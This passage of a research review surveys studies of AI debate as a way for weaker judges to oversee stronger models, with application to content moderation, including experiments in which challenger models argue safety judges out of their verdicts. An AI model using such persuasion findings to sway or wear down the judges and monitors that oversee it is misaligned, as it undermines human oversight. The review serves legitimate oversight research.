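Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant then convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent replied, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, though it also rejected slightly more of the right ones. For moderation, where the main worry is a single model that gives a confident but mistaken verdict, this suggests that adding an opposing model offers some protection even if it does not raise overall accuracy.

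### What changes when debaters train to win

The debaters in these studies followed prompts, whereas the 2018 proposal depends on training them. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about hidden stories. Each debater made an opening speech and then replied to the other's. Each speech was rewarded according to the judge's expected final confidence in the debater's answer, so training did not require knowing which answer was correct. They trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on earlier human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing with whoever was speaking.

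After this training, the judge's accuracy on debates was four percentage points higher. Training consultants to convince the same judge did not improve accuracy. This supports the central idea of the 2018 proposal, that competition rewards honest arguments more than dishonest ones, though the evidence comes from only one task, with one small model and an information gap.

Arnesen and colleagues added a comparison that most studies leave out. In "double consultancy", two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both speeches. This removed most of the difference between debate and ordinary consultancy. Having a case for each answer evidently helped the judge much more than having the debaters reply to each other. Unlike debate, double consultancy did not become more accurate as the models became more persuasive.

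ExplainHM's debaters never see each other's text, so it is a double consultancy under this definition. Its results therefore can't show whether rebuttal would help with memes, but the story experiments give some reason to think it wouldn't help much.

### A critic for a judge that can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that have all the information but less ability. Their procedure has three roles:

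1. A *proposer* solves a problem.
2. A *critic*, played by the same model, reads the solution and states whether it agrees. It may agree, but it can't change its position later.
3. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments of both, and decides whether the solution is correct.

No model has to defend a view it rejects. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so the comparison with debate is fairer than one where half the time the consultant must defend an answer it judges false.

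The problems came from two collections. One has 976 competitive programming problems, each solved by writing a program that passes a set of hidden tests. The other, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 puzzles that require working out a rule from examples and producing a grid that follows it exactly. Working alone, the debaters solved 61% to 74% of the problems, and the judges solved 13% to 65%. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, so a judge could not score well by accepting everything.

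The table shows how much macro-F1 rose from consultancy to debate for each pair of models. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself, for example by running an input through the program step by step.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
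| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the judges and made no detectable difference to the other two. gpt-oss-20B scored slightly higher with debate than with consultancy, but half a point lower than when it was shown the solution with no arguments.

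### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues conclude that, to help, a critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the solution. This was true of the three pairs that gained from debate. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points, so neither critic could help its judge much. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone is not enough.

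The judge also has to check the critic's objection. Suppose the critic objects that a program fails when the input is an empty list. The judge can find out whether this is true by working through the program with an empty list, but not by weighing the critic's disagreement against the proposer's confidence. Among the solutions it judged correctly, gpt-oss-20B had checked 82% in consultancies, which have no critic, but only 31% in debates.

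Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other. As Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, their explanation is a plausible hypothesis that needs testing on new models, because there were only five pairs and they worked out the explanation from those same results.

Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Opus 4.5, by contrast, was too quick to reject puzzle answers it could not work out for itself when it was shown only a solution. Adding one critique made it accept 33 points more of the correct solutions and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones, which suggests that a good critic can correct a judge that is too strict as well as one that is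 too lenient.

### One critique does most of the work

Elasky and colleagues also tested a shorter version, in which the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening statement but none of the later speeches. The three judges that benefited from debate gave the same verdict in both versions in 94% to 99% of cases, and their macro-F1 did not differ significantly between the two. Most of the improvement in the jailbreak experiment also came from the first round. A developer who wants only a verdict can therefore skip the later speeches. Elasky and colleagues note that these speeches might still be useful for training debaters, which they did not study.

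The gain does not seem to come from the extra computation alone. Adding a second consultant gave the judges more to read, but this consultant solved the programming problem and defended its own solution without independently checking the first one's work. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 71.7% with two consultants and 69.5% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. For the smaller pair, it fell from 69.4% with one consultant to 63.8% with two.

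The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which had also played the debaters. They also tried a simpler prompt, because in the original the judge was told to distrust the proposer and build its own counterexamples. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent.

| What the judge read | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
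|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Solution and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

Scores with a critic were almost the same in all four columns, while scores without one varied by up to 14 points. With the weaker judge, debate beat consultancy by 14 points under the original prompt but by only 7 under the simpler one. About half of the original gain for this judge therefore came from a prompt that lowered its scores without a critic. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the difference was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

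For a company, the first row may be the most important. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 from 66.1% to 80.1% without any debate, and a company that can afford the larger model as a debater can also use it as the judge. It can't make that replacement when the weaker judge stands in for a person, which is the case that most interests researchers who study debate as oversight. The stable scores with a critic are encouraging for that case because they suggest that a good critique can make up for a lot of weakness in the judge.

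### Letting the models change their minds

When debaters must hold their positions, the judge has to resolve the whole disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried having the models resolve it themselves. Two models, called consultants, answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the "crux", the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. For the post about the new family and the bins, the crux might be whether the family comes from abroad. Each consultant then reconsiders and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

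The test used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions, selected so that exactly one consultant had started with the right answer to each. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows average accuracy over two pairs of consultants and three collections of questions.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
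| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

All three ways of consulting the models made the judge far more accurate than it was alone, but that is a low standard on questions selected in this way. One of the two consultants was always right at the start, so picking one at random would have given 50% accuracy. Debate did no better than chance, and worse than letting the consultants write separately. Disagreement resolution was the most accurate of the three, but always trusting the more accurate consultant would have been slightly better.

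A judge may not know which consultant is more accurate, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of questions where each consultant's initial answers were right about half the time. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions and scored above 50% in nine, so its advantage does not come only from following the more accurate consultant.

Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths, using one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points more accurate than debate on average. With the two stronger groups of judges, debate was more accurate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. These figures do not measure gains over a judge working alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can get useful information from a conflict that only confuses a weak one.

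The consultants agreed at least 96% of the time, and when they did, the judge had very little influence. GPT-4o mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the judge almost never caught the consultants' shared mistakes. A platform that used this procedure for moderation could show users a sensible exchange about the crux, but the reason for the verdict would usually be that two models had agreed.

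### What a debater can add when the judge sees the post

In most harmfulness systems, the judge can see the whole meme, post or reply, so we can learn little about these systems from the results on hidden stories. A debate might raise accuracy a great deal if the debaters could see the thread around the post about the bins and the judge could not. But a thread of 20 messages fits easily into a model's instructions, and in the experiments judges with the full text did better than model judges who read a debate about it, so the designer should give the judge the thread. Debate becomes attractive when the material is too long for whoever decides, such as a human moderator with a long queue who has to assess months of messages between two accounts.

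When there is no such gap, a debater can contribute a reading the judge missed or background knowledge the judge lacks. A missed reading is fairly easy to check. If a critic says that "has discovered that bins exist" mocks the family as uncivilised, the judge can reread the sentence to see whether it supports that. A claim that a phrase is a coded insult in some online community is much harder to check, because nothing in the post confirms or refutes it. The judge has to know already, look it up, or take the critic's word for it, and the two judges that gained nothing from debate tended to take the critic's word. A system could require critics to support such claims with a source that software can verify, as the quotation tool did for the stories.

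The Multi-Agent Judge is encouraging because its debates raised agreement with human labels even though the judge could see the whole reply and the same model played every role. This is consistent with the condition that the critic should be more accurate than the judge, since a model may detect more harm when prompted to look for it. In the Qwen experiment, a critique also added 4.6 points when the critic and the judge were the same model. But the Multi-Agent Judge paper does not report how accurate the critic was alone, so it is unknown whether the condition held.

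Doubtful reference labels make the comparison harder. Elasky and colleagues had this problem with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks. One task requires a value for each date in a range, including the first and last. A range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten values, but the hidden test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them and was scored as wrong. In earlier experiments on this collection, judges who had seen a debate accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame the tasks for this and found at least one problem in 57% of them, most often an ambiguous description.

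Contested labels on hateful posts may well cause as much trouble as ambiguous descriptions can in programming. A debate that brings out a defensible reading of a post will lower the judge's measured accuracy whenever the annotators preferred the other reading. Debaters could also learn to argue about the annotators instead of the post. Michael and colleagues noticed that when a question about a story was ambiguous, the debaters argued about what the question's writer had probably meant, because that determined who won.

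A correct verdict also does not guarantee a sound explanation. In trial debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found a case in which the critic approved the proposer's correct final number but had accepted the most important step of the proof without checking it. That debate would receive a perfect score, yet a user who relied on the transcript to understand the proof would get no warning that this step had not been verified.

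### What a developer can check beforehand

Before building the rest of the system, a developer can use a sample of posts with reference labels to test whether the critic is more accurate than the judge. The judge labels each post without any arguments, the critic labels the same posts separately, and the developer compares their macro-F1 scores. It makes sense to score the posts on which annotators agreed separately from those on which they disagreed. If the critic scores higher only on the disputed posts, its labels may just be closer to the majority's taste.

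The comparison works only if the critic is free to agree. In ExplainHM, one debater argues that every meme is harmful, so its stance contains no information about the meme and its accuracy isn't worth measuring. Elasky and colleagues also say that their test does not easily apply to debaters with assigned positions. To use it, a designer would have to let the critic decide whether to object, or ask the same model for its own verdict before assigning it a side.

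A developer can test whether the judge checks the critic's claims by planting errors in some critiques, such as misquoting the post, citing a policy clause that doesn't exist or attributing the post to the wrong person. A judge that checks should reject these objections and accept the same objections when the details are right. The developer should present the critic's statement in the form the finished system will use, because gpt-oss-20B checked most solutions when it worked without a critic and stopped checking when it had one. The developer should also test false background claims separately, since a judge that checks quotations may still accept any claim about slang.

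The developer should also compare the full debate with cheaper alternatives on the same posts: the judge alone, the judge with one critique, two cases written separately, and a stronger judge with no debate. These comparisons need a fairly large sample. Elasky and colleagues had almost a thousand programming problems for the two pairs that gained nothing, and still couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about three to five points. A test on 200 posts could easily miss a gain of that size or show one that isn't there.

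## Safety judges that change their verdict when challenged

A debate can correct a judge only if argument can change the judge's verdict. But if every objection changes it, the verdict depends on who spoke last. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Zhao, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured how easily nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI abandon a verdict when challenged.

### Verdicts and challenges

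The models judged items from six datasets. WildGuard and AEGIS contain chatbot replies to dangerous requests, and HH-RLHF contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. ToxiGen contains statements about demographic groups, some of them toxic. The other two datasets cover AI-written text and answers to political questions. The models judged 100 items from each safety or toxicity dataset, once with a yes-or-no answer and once on a five-point scale. They judged the political answers on two separate questions, which brings the total to 14 tasks.

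Zhao and colleagues recorded each model's first verdict and then tried to shift it. A yes-or-no verdict counted as changed if it switched sides, and a score on a five-point scale counted as changed if it moved by at least two points. For comparison, they made trivial alterations: they repeated the request, added random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two opposed arguments. These alterations changed 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

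They then used challenges of rising strength:

- *Doubt* asks the judge to reconsider but gives no reason.
- *Argument* adds a short case for the opposite verdict.
- *Expert* attributes such a case to an experienced specialist.
- *Three reviewers* presents three cases as the work of independent reviewers who all reached the opposite verdict.
- *Adaptive argument* comes from another model, which reads the conversation so far and attacks the judge's latest answer.

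Language models wrote all the arguments, and the expert and the reviewers were fictitious. The challenges continued for up to ten turns, and the judge received the same challenge every time except in the adaptive version. Zhao and colleagues also tried mixing the first four kinds of challenge, but this was usually less effective than repeating the three reviewers' cases.

### How often the verdicts changed

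Zhao and colleagues report in their summary that judges changed 25–71% of verdicts under fixed challenges and 62–91% under adaptive argument. The first range matches only the results for the three reviewers' challenge on yes-or-no tasks. Across all the fixed challenges and both the yes-or-no and five-point scales, the averages run from 2% to 71%. The second range counts a verdict as changed if any of three adaptive models changed it. The average after ten turns was 54.5% for yes-or-no verdicts and 44.5% for five-point scores, presumably for one adaptive model at a time.

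The table shows the percentage of safety and toxicity verdicts that changed, averaged over the nine judges. In the last column, a verdict again counts as changed if any of the three adaptive models changed it.

| Dataset and scale | Doubt | Argument | Expert | Three reviewers | Adaptive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety), yes/no | 28.0 | 17.9 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 69.7 |
| WildGuard, five-point | 11.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 39.5 | 76.4 |
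| AEGIS (safety), yes/no | 33.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 30.7 | 78.6 |
| AEGIS, five-point | 13.6 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 72.3 |
| HH-RLHF (safety), yes/no | 19.4 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| HH-RLHF, five-point | 11.6 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 39.1 | 81.8 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity), yes/no | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| ToxiGen, five-point | 10.2 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 62.4 |

In seven of the eight rows, asking the judge to reconsider without giving a reason changed more verdicts than presenting an argument. Repetition seems to be responsible, because after a single turn, arguments had changed more verdicts across the six datasets than requests to reconsider had. Perhaps a judge that has rebutted an argument once can easily do so again, but has nothing to rebut when it is repeatedly asked to reconsider without a reason. Many of these changes cannot be due to good arguments, because the judge was given no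 argument in those cases.

The plain argument and the expert's opinion drew on the same pool of texts, so the difference between them shows roughly how much the expert's supposed experience added, which was never more than four percentage points. The three reviewers were much more effective, but they supplied three arguments as well as a claim of agreement, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

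How consistent a judge was after trivial alterations was a poor predictor of whether it would keep its verdicts when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts after trivial alterations, the lowest rate of the nine judges, but 44% under sustained challenge. Grok 4.1 Reasoning had the highest rate after trivial alterations, 9%, but the lowest under challenge, 19%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro came next under challenge, at 20% and 21%. These three were the only judges that reasoned before answering. Grok 4.1 without reasoning changed 35% of its verdicts under challenge. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might do better with it on.

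How often a model kept its verdict when challenged also varied between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 40% of its yes-or-no verdicts on WildGuard and 83% of its five-point scores on HH-RLHF. In preliminary tests, *Judge Reliability Harness* found that none of four judges was reliable on all four benchmarks, which included safety and misuse. Developers therefore have to test a judge on the kind of content their platform handles.

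### Were the changes for the worse?

Five of the six datasets have reference labels. On these, 56–63% of the verdict changes under fixed challenges moved away from the label, depending on the kind of challenge, and 70% did under adaptive argument. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the changes consistently reflect giving in more than accurate reassessment. But these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges were right initially.

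Suppose a judge is right on 60 of 100 posts, and a challenger changes 20 of its verdicts at random. On average, 12 right verdicts become wrong and eight wrong ones become right, so 60% of the changes introduce errors and the judge's accuracy falls to 56%. The challenger's arguments carried no information about the right answer and did not favour the wrong one. Accuracy fell because most of the judge's original verdicts were right, so random changes affected more right verdicts than wrong ones.

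More generally, let *a* be the judge's starting accuracy, *r* the chance that a right verdict changes and *w* the chance that a wrong one does. The harmful share of the changes is

H = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·w)

If right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to change, H equals *a*. For different starting accuracies, the table shows the probability that a wrong verdict changed divided by the probability that a right one did, calculated with this formula.

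| Starting accuracy | If 60% of changes were harmful | If 70% of changes were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.67 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 6.00 | 3.86 |

Zhao and colleagues do not report the judges' starting accuracy. An appendix describes a judge that is right 60% of the time, but this is an invented example with five items. If the real judges started near 60%, the fixed challenges did about as well as changing verdicts at random. If the real judges started near 80%, wrong verdicts were more than twice as likely to change as right ones, so the judges were responding partly to the merits of the case, although their accuracy fell.

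The increase to 70% under adaptive argument is also ambiguous. If a challenger changed every verdict, the share of harmful changes would equal the judges' starting accuracy, whatever the quality of its arguments. Adaptive argument changed far more verdicts than most fixed challenges, so that share should rise somewhat if the judges' starting accuracy was above 70%.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) reports the missing figures for a different task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older models, judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and a challenger then argued for the other one. The judges' first verdicts were right, meaning they matched human preferences, in 68% of cases. After the challenge, the judges changed 45% of their right verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones. Of these changes, 64% were from right to wrong, slightly less than the 68% expected from random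 changes. The judges were therefore a little better than random at deciding when to give in, but their accuracy would still have dropped from 68% to about 55%.

In a second experiment, Dutta and Moharir had the challenger argue for an answer chosen without regard to the judge's first verdict, so about half the challenges supported that verdict. The judges still changed 19% of their verdicts. But they ended with the answer the challenger favoured 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request to reconsider, so they must have moved away from that answer about as often as towards it. Being challenged seems to have mattered more than what the challenger said.

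### New reasons for the new verdict

A judge that changes its verdict also has to change its explanation. Dutta and Moharir compared the judges' justifications before and after each change of verdict and found an average overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as a sign that the judges made up new reasons after giving in instead of correcting an error in the old ones.

If a judge changes its verdict when challenged, little overlap between its old and new justifications is weak evidence that it gave way to pressure, because a judge that had noticed a mistake would also give different reasons. Checking whether the new justification identifies what was wrong with the old one would be more informative. Suppose a judge first calls a post about a new family and the bins harmless because it is only about rubbish. If the judge later rules the post harmful and writes that it had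 overlooked the word "new", a moderator can check that correction. If it only writes a different paragraph about stereotypes, the moderator cannot tell whether it discovered something in the post or gave way to pressure.

Dutta and Moharir propose requiring a judge to name a substantive error before changing its verdict. The rule would make changes easier to check, though a judge might learn to name errors it had not made.

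### A challenger that always disagrees

In *Jagged Judges*, the challenger argues against every verdict, so it argues for a wrong answer whenever the judge is right. A critic that could agree with the judge would challenge fewer correct verdicts.

If the judge that is right on 60 of 100 posts gives in to half of all challenges, challenging every verdict would make it lose 30 right verdicts and correct 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy would fall to 50%. A critic that recognises right and wrong verdicts 80% of the time, and challenges only those it disagrees with, would challenge 12 of the right verdicts and 32 of the wrong ones. The judge would again give in to half, losing six right verdicts and correcting 16 wrong ones, and its accuracy would rise to 70%. The judge is no better at weighing arguments in the second case, but most of the challenges are to wrong verdicts.

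This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) provide some further support in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. When they paired a very small model with much stronger ones for up to three rounds of rebuttal, the final decisions were 29 to 32 points more accurate than those of the first round. Pairs of equally strong models gained at most five points. However, the program counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for option A and did not record how often this happened. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from later rounds replacing these answers.

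### Hard items, and nobody to answer the challenger

Zhao and colleagues chose difficult items for most of their datasets, which raises the rates at which verdicts change. When they repeated the yes-or-no test on 100 ordinary WildGuard items, fixed challenges changed 12–20% of verdicts instead of 18–29%, while adaptive argument still changed about 70%. They did not run this check on toxic posts.

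The study did not challenge human annotators in the same way, so it is unknown whether people would keep their verdicts more often. A moderator who heard that three colleagues disagreed might reasonably reconsider too. The judges could not find out that the reviewers were invented.

The biggest difference from a debate is that nobody defends the first verdict. One party argues for one side, so the test is closer to consultancy, except that the judge has already given a verdict. In a debate about the bins, an opponent could have answered each argument that the post is harmless before the judge decided. The results provide little evidence about how often a judge would be misled in a debate.

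These findings apply more directly to automated appeals, one of the uses Zhao and colleagues suggest for judges that can discuss their verdicts. A user whose post was removed could have a chatbot write ten increasingly clever objections, and in most appeals nobody would argue for keeping the post down. A real appeal can also bring in new facts, for example that the family at number 12 moved from the next street, whereas the challengers in the experiment could only reinterpret an item the judge had already read. An appeals system could therefore reopen a case for new evidence and limit how often a user may repeat an argument.

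### Judges that hear both sides

One of the tests with trivial alterations resembles a debate more closely. The judge read a case for each verdict before deciding, and Zhao and colleagues then reversed the order of the two cases. This changed at most 5.4% of verdicts on every safety and toxicity task, which is encouraging for systems such as ExplainHM that show the judge two opposed rationales. But the test only compares the two orders, so it does not measure how often reading both cases changed the verdict the judge would have given without them.

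Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied a judge that chooses between a factual explanation and a persuasive false one. They count how often it picks the false one, and also weight each choice by the judge's confidence:

weighted rate = Σ oᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if the judge chose the false answer to question *i* and 0 otherwise. The judge's confidence, cᵢ, combines its stated rating with the probability that the model gave to its answer.

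Suppose a judge picks the false answer to three of ten questions. If its confidence is 0.9 on those three and 0.5 on the other seven, its confidence-weighted error rate is 2.7/6.2, or about 44%. With the confidence levels reversed, the rate is 1.5/7.8, or about 19%. A platform that sent low-confidence verdicts to a moderator could catch many errors if the judge was less confident when wrong, but would mostly pick out correct verdicts if it was more confident when wrong. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, the judges always stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100, even for verdicts they soon abandoned, so their ratings would have been of little use for choosing which verdicts to send.

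The measure counts every wrong choice as a case of persuasion overriding truth, although the judge might have chosen the same answer without reading either text. It also requires an answer known to be false, which a disputed post may not have.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measure persuadability without needing a right answer. They took 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Several language models of varying skill acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. Other models read one advocate's argument for each side and decided the case, and the study measured how much the outcome depended on which advocate had argued which side. Reading arguments from two advocates instead of one changed how persuadable a model appeared, which is another reason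 not to apply the rates from *Jagged Judges* to debates.

A moderation team could run the same test on disputed posts. Suppose a judge calls 60 of 100 posts harmful when a strong model argues for "harmful" and a weak one for "harmless", but only 35 when the models swap sides. At least 25 of the 100 verdicts then depend on which model argues which side, a reason that appears in neither rationale. Some of this influence may be legitimate, because a stronger debater may notice an allusion that a weaker one misses. Suttle and Lillis therefore also examine whether an argument's legal content or its rhetorical form persuades the judge, and compare the models' preferences with experts' assessments of the arguments.

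Many debate systems use the same model as debater and judge, which could make the judge easier to persuade. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude Opus 4.6, acting as an adaptive challenger, changed 70% of its own verdicts but 47% of verdicts by other companies' models. Grok 4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, changing 19% of its own verdicts and 36% of the others'. These differences partly reflect how easily each judge changes its verdicts in general, which Claude Opus 4.6 did fairly easily and Grok 4.1 Reasoning did not. The comparison therefore does not establish that models are especially persuasive to themselves.

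### Disagreement between judges as a warning

Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to predict which verdicts would change that needed little computation. The best predictor was how strongly the nine judges agreed before any challenge. The rank correlation between agreement and the rate of change averaged −0.59, where −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other, and it was negative for every combination of task and challenge. Repeating the request to a single judge gave a weaker signal, with an average strength of 0.42, and reversing the order of two arguments gave 0.37.

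Safety judges that disagree at first probably change their verdicts more often because the items they split on are hard to classify. On WildGuard's yes-or-no task, the three reviewers changed 26.6% of verdicts where the human annotators had been unanimous and 37.0% where they had not. Dutta and Moharir found a similar pattern with two judges. Challenges changed 43% of verdicts when the judges had agreed at first and 75% when they had disagreed, though they had disagreed on only 17 pairs of answers.

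A moderation system could have several models judge each post once, without debate, and send the posts they disagree on to a person. Nine calls per post would be expensive, so a platform might reserve the panel for appeals or for posts that a cheaper classifier scores as uncertain. The platform would have to choose the cut-off for agreement using its own data, because the correlation shows only that verdicts tend to be steadier when agreement is stronger. Zhao and colleagues' main results also don't show how well a smaller panel would work.

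Agreement predicts that a verdict will last, but a lasting verdict can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that models' errors are strongly correlated. On a benchmark of misleading answer pairs, one small model was right 46.3% of the time with a single vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. If all nine judges miss the same coded insult, their unanimous verdict may survive every challenge. A platform would therefore need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts too.

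In MV-Debate and the system by Mao and colleagues, both described earlier, agents debate only when their first answers differ. If the judges in these systems behave like those in *Jagged Judges*, the posts that trigger a debate are also those on which argument most easily changes a verdict, rightly or wrongly. Developers of such systems should count the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately on those posts, and report them alongside the accuracy before the debate.

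## Human judges: prior beliefs and rhetoric

In many moderation systems, a person makes the final decision. A moderator who reads a debate about a flagged post may already have firm views on immigration, religion or vaccines, and the style of the arguments, as well as their content, may influence the decision. We can learn little about the effect of prior views from the experiments with hidden stories, because hardly anyone has an opinion on a story they haven't read. In ExplainHM's human study, people classified memes much better after reading two opposed rationales, but there were only ten evaluators, too few to compare people with different views.

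### Mistaken beliefs about science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether a debate can correct beliefs people already hold. They chose ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true statement in every pair.

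Participants first stated a general belief, for example on whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed. In each condition, about half the participants had the right general belief ("grounded") and half the wrong one ("erroneous"). Each participant then chose between two specific statements, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and chose again after reading a debate. In one pair, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false one.

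Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Neither copy had information about the participant's beliefs. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for one of the statements and answered the participant's questions. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one condition, so nobody could apply what they had learned from an earlier debate.

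| What participants did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and answered the same question again | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Consulted a single model | 51.3% | 48.8% |

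Only the 16-point gain in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests), and it may be an overestimate. That group started well below 50%, while the others started at 50% to 52%. If its members were partly guessing and had been unlucky, a second guess alone would have brought them closer to 50%. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion. Averaged over all three groups, accuracy rose by about ten points, from 48% to 58%. That is still a useful gain, and consultancy produced none.

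The related question tested whether people had corrected their general belief or only one answer. After a debate about US policy, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to these questions, but the 95% interval for accuracy on them runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

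Participants were more often right when they were confident after reading. In a combined sample, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 27.6% of the total. A platform could therefore give low-confidence judgements a second review, if its moderators' confidence predicts their accuracy equally well.

Carro and colleagues also grouped participants and took majority votes. Their scores rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident participants' votes counted for more. These are the largest gains in the study, partly because the scores started so low. Individuals in the discussion group scored 63.0% after reading a debate, about the same as the unweighted vote, and 62.2% after then talking to each other.

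### Models that already knew most of the answers

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. Results in the table are for models with no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after a debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
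| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma, a very small model, got much worse. The other changes could be due to chance. Even GPT-5.2's gain is fragile, because it amounts to about 11 verdicts in 200 and the model judged every pair of statements twice, with the arguments in a different order each time.

These figures can't show that people are better than models at learning from a debate, although the paper's title suggests it. The commercial models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 21 points more accurate than the people who had gained 16 points. Carro and colleagues similarly say that debate probably helps most when it gives the judge new information, and that the relevant facts were probably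 in the models' training data.

A fairer comparison would use people and models that start with the same accuracy. Carro and colleagues came closer to this by instructing models to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered average starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. When the models had to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Unlike people with mistaken beliefs, the models had to balance an instruction to answer from the assigned point of view against an instruction to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model did this.

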